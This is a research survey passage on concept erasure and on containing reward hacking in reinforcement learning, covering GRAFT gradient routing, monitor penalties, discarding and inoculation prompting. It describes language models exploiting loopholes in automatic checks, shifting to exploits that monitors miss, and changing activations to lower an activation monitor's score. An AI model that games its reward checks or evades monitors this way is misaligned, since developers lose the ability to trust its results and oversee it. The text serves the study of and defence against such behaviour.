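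Later training can also weaken the effect of LEACE. When Belrose and colleagues applied it, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the cleaned representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. This refitting changed only the last layer. If the encoder trains further, the difference between the group averages may shift to a new direction that the old projection does not remove. The developer would have to recompute the projection during training, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would then learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. No experiment of this kind has settled how much protection LEACE would keep in a relearning test.

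### When the attribute predicts the task

If the attribute is correlated with the task label, removing it perfectly limits how accurate any classifier that uses the representation can be. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other have a positive label. If the representation is independent of the group, the classifier must predict "positive" at the same rate for both. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least 60 percentage points, the difference between their rates of positive labels. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 70%, even if the original data allowed perfect predictions.

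*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind for domain adaptation, where the attribute is the source of the data. The bound is on the combined error across both sources, and it depends on how much their label distributions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) notes that the bound applies to any algorithm, and that the minimum combined error rises as a method aligns the two sources better. A soft penalty lets the developer stop short of full alignment and keep some accuracy while allowing some leakage, but neither a better solver nor a larger adversary changes the bound.

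Ravfogel and colleagues reused Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter data and found that removing race information by iterative projection reduced sentiment accuracy more when race and sentiment were more strongly correlated. With race and sentiment balanced, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive messages and 20% of the negative ones came from one group, it fell from 84% to 67%. If the test messages had the same proportions, complete removal would have limited accuracy to 70%, so most of that loss was unavoidable. But at proportions of 70% and 30%, accuracy fell from 81% to 66%, far below the limit of 80%, so the projection must also have removed useful information.

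The avoidable part of the accuracy loss partly depends on the model's representation. Akbari and colleagues found that with profession labels, their method could hide gender in DeepSeek's representations with only a small drop in profession accuracy, while the drop for BERT was much larger. Both models were tested on the same biographies, so much of BERT's drop came from how it stored gender and profession information.

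A developer can also choose to remove only some of the information about a feature. He et al. study hospital X-rays shared for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The images also show whether the patient has a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess better than chance whether the patient has a tube, so the hospital might only want to hide what the image reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. That requires equal averages for patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, instead of across all patients.

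The two requirements conflict. If patients with and without a tube have the same average representation within each diagnosis, each group's overall average depends only on its mix of diagnoses. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations with and without a collapsed lung, and let β be the share of collapsed lungs among patients with a tube minus the share among patients without one. The two groups' overall averages then differ by β(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if tube and diagnosis are unrelated (β = 0) or the average representation is the same with and without a collapsed lung (m₁ = m₀).

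In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, LEACE left information about the second attribute within groups that shared the first, in all four image models. In the X-rays, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, although an ordinary test across all patients suggested that this information had been removed. The variant by He and colleagues, which equalizes the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, but it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

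The weaker requirement suits cases where the task label is legitimate information. It would be a poor choice for a hiring model trained on biased past decisions, because by design it preserves whatever those decisions reveal about an applicant's sex.

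## Routing flagged behaviour or penalising it in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the undesired signal can come from the reward itself. For example, a developer may reward a model for writing programs that pass an automatic check, and the model may learn to exploit a loophole in the check. Developers therefore add a monitor, such as a simple rule or another language model, to flag attempts that contain an exploit. Monitors miss some exploits, so the result depends on what the developer does with the flags.

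The usual choice is to subtract a penalty from the reward for flagged attempts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published by Ward, Hu and colleagues in October 2026, shows the difficulty with this in a toy environment. A small model answers simple questions and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On some questions, a loophole adds 0.1 for using certain filler words, and the monitor detects only some of those words. The table compares three correct answers, with a penalty of 2 as an example.

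| Answer | Original reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No filler word | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One filler word the monitor recognises | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| One filler word the monitor misses | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Under the original reward, the two exploits score the same. With the penalty, the unflagged exploit has the highest reward of any answer, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. Discarding the flagged attempts doesn't help either, because the first and last rows remain and the last still has the higher reward.

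Routing does not change the rewards in the middle column. The monitor's flags determine only which parameters learn from an attempt, so the complete model gains nothing by switching to an exploit that the monitor misses. The model can learn the flagged exploit, and the developer later deletes the parameters that learned it.

Missed exploits are also more dangerous in reinforcement learning than missed documents in pretraining, because the model produces its own training data. Once an unflagged exploit gets slightly more reward than honest work, the model uses it more often, and the next batch contains more of it.

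### How GRAFT divides the updates

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). Before GRAFT, only Cloud and colleagues had tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning, in a small gridworld.

The developer freezes a pretrained model and adds two small adapters of equal size to the MLP in every layer. The layer then computes

MLP(x) + kept(x) + removable(x),

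where both adapters start with an output of zero. In the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, each has 64 hidden units per layer, and together they add about 0.7% to the parameters. Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. They suggest that this is because two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix add up to a single change, W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were unrestricted matrices, every unflagged attempt would send them identical gradients, and they would learn the same things.

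At each training step, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem with both adapters on. Ordinary training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, gives each attempt an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. GRAFT changes the average. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each, and two unflagged ones earn 1 and 0. The group average is 0.75, so before the division the unflagged attempts would get 0.25 and −0.75. The kept adapter learns only from these two, and on balance it would learn to make its own attempts less likely. GRAFT subtracts the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, which gives them 0.5 and −0.5.

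Unflagged attempts then update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, at double strength and under the modified optimizer rule described earlier. The separation does not depend on reward or penalty. It is hard for every attempt the monitor flags, but does not apply to any it misses.

So far, nothing has trained the kept adapter to work alone. GRAFT therefore mixes in *anchor* attempts, which the model makes with the removable adapter off, ideally in a separate environment without loopholes. These attempts update only the kept adapter. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

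### An arithmetic puzzle with loopholes

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and returns its answer as code. A short supervised phase beforehand made the model explore exploits more consistently. The setup has several kinds of loophole, and the monitor catches every exploit of one kind and none of the others. The table counts exploits of all kinds.

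| Training | Runs | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | 3 | About 26%, all unflagged |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | 3 | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 8 | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchors | 3 | 0.4% |

The penalised models stopped using the flagged exploit altogether, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have thought them free of exploits. When Ward and colleagues selected the best of the competing models by what such a developer could measure, they got a penalised model that used exploits on 28% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

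On a version of the puzzle without loopholes, GRAFT's final models solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model had before reinforcement learning, though the rates in an appendix table, 79.2% and 60.2%, differ by 19 points. Two adapters without routing did equally well on this measure, so routing explains the difference in exploits but not the improvement in skill.

The near-zero rate is less direct evidence of separation than it seems. Before ablation, the GRAFT models used the flagged exploit on up to 38% of attempts, and unflagged kinds did not emerge during training. Ward and colleagues think the flagged exploit preempted the others, because a model that already earns full reward has little to gain from trying others. The kept adapter therefore rarely had an unflagged exploit to learn from. A penalty removes this protection because the model no longer gains from using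 the flagged exploit. But the protection also depends on the monitor recognising an exploit that is at least as easy as those it misses and earns at least as much reward.

The removable adapter learned more than one trick. On a second set of programming problems with loopholes, the models used exploits 11.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, 39.6% after it, and 9.9% after the adapter was ablated. Much of the increase came from a kind of exploit that was impossible in the puzzle.

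### Six environments with a penalty in the anchors

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, including the one with filler words, with three runs per setting. Only half of the prompts in each environment had a loophole, and the model could learn to tell which ones did.

Here GRAFT itself included a penalty. Separate anchor environments were hard to design for such a weak model, so the anchor attempts, a fifth of the total, came from the same environment, with the removable adapter off and a penalty of 2 on whatever the monitor flagged. Raising the proportion of anchors moves the method from routing towards penalising, and if every attempt were an anchor, it would be ordinary penalised training.

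Penalising or discarding flagged attempts almost eliminated the exploits the monitor recognised, but left high rates of those it missed. GRAFT's final models had the lowest exploit rates of any method tested and did better on the intended tasks than the original model. In some environments, the complete model kept producing unflagged exploits throughout training, so preemption can't explain the low exploit rates there. The kept adapter must have learned less from those exploits than the complete model did, as expected from the absorption argument.

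Another test removed the penalty and used prompts without loopholes as anchors. The final models still used no exploits, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor, so routing can contain exploits without the penalty. Penalised training left exploits in five of the environments even when half of its data came from these clean prompts. The benefit of this version of routing for the intended tasks is less clear, since training on the clean prompts alone often recovered better performance.

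Without anchors of any kind, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of these environments and below the original model's in a third. On the arithmetic puzzle, removing the anchors lowered the solve rate only from 79.2% to 77.8%, but Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchors necessary there too.

### Learning from recorded attempts

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts instead of its own. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models working through programming tasks in many steps. Half of the recordings contained exploits, and a fifth of those were labelled. About 44% of the unlabelled recordings therefore contained exploits. A random 1% of the unlabelled recordings served as anchors, with any exploits left in.

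The test used 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt to look for exploits. With that prompt, the GRAFT model used no exploits. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each used them on about 30% of tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing used them on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks without exploits as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

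Because the recordings were fixed, the model could not have avoided unflagged exploits by exploring less. Leakage alone cannot explain a rate below that of perfect filtering, where the exploit data never reach any parameter. One possible explanation is that the kept adapter learned to oppose the removable one. On an honest recording, the removable adapter makes an exploit more likely, and the kept adapter can reduce the error by making it less likely. After the removable adapter is gone, only the kept adapter's opposing effect remains. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing to look for exploits when asked is not always desirable, because it means ignoring the user's instructions.

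Without the prompt that asks for exploits, most methods used exploits on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and two adapters without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, so the experiment supports routing mainly when that prompt is used.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail, and they don't estimate how often this happens elsewhere. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares penalties with discarding in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The comparison does not include routing, and it is not fully independent evidence because Wong also co-authored the GRAFT paper. The main environment consists of programming problems with a loophole in the grading, and the researchers ran each setup with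 ten seeds.

A passing program earns 3, on top of 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3. Suppose the monitor is right with probability *a*, its errors are random, and the model solves a share *s* of the problems honestly. The expected rewards are

exploit: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor accuracy of 0.9 and a solve rate of 0.35, the exploit earns a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. An honest attempt earns more whenever the accuracy *a* exceeds 1 − *s*/2, where *s* is the solve rate, which is 0.825 in this case. An exploit that the monitor always misses earns 3.5, however accurate the monitor is on everything else. Penalties can therefore work despite many random monitoring errors, but only if there are very few systematic ones.

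The experimental results are consistent with this. When the penalty was based on either of two realistic monitors, most runs still ended in exploitation. Simulated monitors with random errors prevented exploitation at least as well, with similar or lower accuracy. Easier problems, which raise *s*, also reduced exploitation, but they did so even without a monitor, so the size of the penalty can't be the only reason.

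Discarding has a different weakness, and the exploit took over in four of ten runs even with a monitor that recognised every completed exploit. The monitor flagged an attempt only if the exploit succeeded and the program was otherwise wrong. Attempts that tried the exploit and failed, or that also solved the problem, stayed in the training data. Those that solved the problem earned reward, so the model learned to try the exploit more often, even though no completed exploit contributed to the reward-based gradient. A penalty would at least have discouraged the completed exploits. This weakness did not show in an earlier version of the benchmark, with three seeds and half as many training steps, where penalising and discarding with a perfect monitor both kept the exploit below 1% of answers.

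This result matters for routing because GRAFT's kept adapter has the same gap in its training data. It learns nothing from flagged attempts but learns normally from related behaviour that the monitor does not flag. GRAFT differs in that its removable adapter is present during those unflagged attempts and may learn the habit. Whether it would do so in this benchmark is unknown.

Discarding had one advantage over penalties when the monitors read the model's activations. A penalty rewards the model for changing in ways that lower the monitor's score, and Wong and colleagues found such changes under penalties but none under discarding. Exploits that the monitor had missed from the start still spread. With language models as monitors, discarding brought no benefit.

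Strong penalties also made training unstable. Wong and colleagues tested a graded penalty that rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and returned worthless answers. The monitor penalised so many honest attempts that an empty or irrelevant answer could earn more than a real but unsuccessful one. Only 12 of all 670 runs collapsed in this way, and two of those collapses came from a different change to the reward. Routing removes this cause of collapse, because a flag never lowers a reward outside the penalised anchors.

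However, penalties can work when the monitor is better. In two other environments, medical questions and short biographies, Wong and colleagues used a more capable language model as the monitor, made it flag more readily and added easier problems. Penalties then cut unwanted answers by 23 percentage points on the medical questions, to the level of training without the loophole, and by 86 points on the biographies, fully suppressing them. Ward and colleagues tested only simple rule-based monitors in reinforcement learning, so it isn't known whether GRAFT would improve on a penalty with a monitor this good.

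### Supplying the behaviour during training

Several softer methods temporarily make the undesired behaviour more likely during training, without blocking any gradients. They then remove whatever made it more likely. The aim is to leave the model with little pressure to learn the behaviour itself. Part of the absorption argument relies on the same reasoning about smaller errors.

Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the undesired behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model is used (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). In supervised fine-tuning on programs that all contained exploits, two of the four instructions tested produced a model that wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually worked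 better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In another task, though, changing one word in an instruction made it much less effective.

Results for inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning vary widely. On the same arithmetic puzzle, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models used exploits in nearly all training attempts, but almost never once the instruction was removed. Ward and colleagues found that their best instruction reduced exploits but did not eliminate them, and that the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. When only half of the prompts had loopholes, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures. In programming tests from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), average exploit rates after inoculation ranged from 23% to 45% across four prompts, with a spread of 10 to 17 points for each. Without any intervention, the rate was 49.8% under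 the training prompt.

Under this method, every parameter learns from every example, so the undesired behaviour stays in the model, and whether it appears depends on the context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows this in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. These models behaved better on standard tests but still misbehaved on some other prompts, including harmless ones. Deleting an adapter at least removes the weights where the behaviour was meant to collect.

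Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a fixed vector that the developer adds to the model's activations during training. Ward and colleagues computed this vector as the average difference between activations on attempts with and without exploits. It only partly reduced exploits on the puzzle, and it seems to have damaged the model more generally. On HumanEval, a separate programming test, the steered models solved 36% of the problems, compared with 61% before reinforcement learning and 69% for GRAFT. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) says that earlier work recommended the method because it preserved abilities, but did not check whether it weakened refusals.

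Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared prompting and steering with a frozen adapter. They train this adapter on the undesired behaviour alone, freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns the real task, and then discard it. Unlike an instruction, this works for behaviour that the model refuses to show or can't yet perform. In three tests of such behaviour, the adapters succeeded in all three and steering succeeded in two, while prompting was among the weakest methods. Across nine setups, versions that suppressed the undesired trait more strongly usually kept less of the desired one. The uncertainty was too large to say how much adapters improve on the other methods.

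GRAFT's removable adapter serves a similar purpose, but it learns at the same time as the kept adapter. This may be an advantage in reinforcement learning, where the exploits change as the model changes. An adapter trained beforehand contains only behaviour the developer already had examples of.

Ward and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment that uses no monitor during training. It initialises two LoRA adapters in opposite directions, based on the difference in activations between paired honest and exploiting solutions, then trains both normally on a version of the Qwen3-4B benchmark. Deleting the adapter that started in the exploiting direction lowered the exploit rate from 52.9% to 19.5%. This result falls well short of GRAFT's, but the method required no labels on the model's own attempts.

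There is little evidence that the starting direction itself matters. When the directions were reversed, the final model still had an exploit rate of only 22%, and it solved 15% of the problems instead of 17%. The runs lasted 30 steps, and each evaluation used 32 prompts. LoRA may also have limited the separation, for the reason that led Ward and colleagues to use MLP adapters.

### What routing loses or fails to contain

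It is hard to attribute the stability of the main GRAFT runs to routing. The puzzle runs without any intervention, two of which collapsed, used a learning rate three times as high as GRAFT's. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for most methods, which is fair for comparing the methods' best results but poor for comparing their stability. Two adapters trained without routing, but with GRAFT's lower learning rate and its anchors, reached the same solve rate as GRAFT. The lower learning rate or the anchors may therefore have been enough to keep training stable.

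Routing can also fail because it preserves the reward for exploits. In a variant of one toy environment, the prompts gave only a subtle sign of whether they had a loophole, and the complete model tried the exploit on all of them. It no longer produced honest solutions, so neither adapter could learn from any. A penalty did slightly better because it changes what the model tries. GRAFT's advantage formula may add to the problem even before every attempt is an exploit. If a group contains only one unflagged attempt, its reward equals the average it is compared with, so its advantage is zero and the kept adapter learns nothing from it, even if the solution is correct.

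Containment depends on which exploits the monitor recognises. In a toy environment based on addition, swapping the recognised and unrecognised forms raised the final model's exploit rate to about 60%. What the removable adapter learned from the flagged form evidently didn't carry over to the unflagged one. Random gaps in flagging did less harm. When the monitor flagged only half, a quarter or a tenth of the exploits it could recognise, GRAFT still left fewer exploits than penalties did, though often with worse performance on the intended task.

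Ablation removes some of that performance. Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so part of what the model learns from honest work goes into the adapter that the developer deletes. In four variants of the later programming tests, the complete models used exploits about as rarely as the original model, so there was almost no exploitation to remove, but ablation still lowered their task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

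False alarms should make this loss larger. When the monitor flags an honest attempt by mistake, the attempt trains only the removable adapter, at double strength, and everything the model learns from it is lost when the adapter is removed. Wong and colleagues recommend monitors that flag readily, even if they raise many false alarms, and in their tests this works well when flagged attempts are penalised or discarded. Under routing, such a monitor would send more honest attempts to the removable adapter. The recall experiments did not test this effect, because they did not vary the rate of false alarms.

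Stopping training early is also risky. In some of the toy environments, the exploit rate of the kept adapter alone continued to fall after the full model's reward had levelled off, so a developer who watched only the reward would have stopped before the separation was complete.
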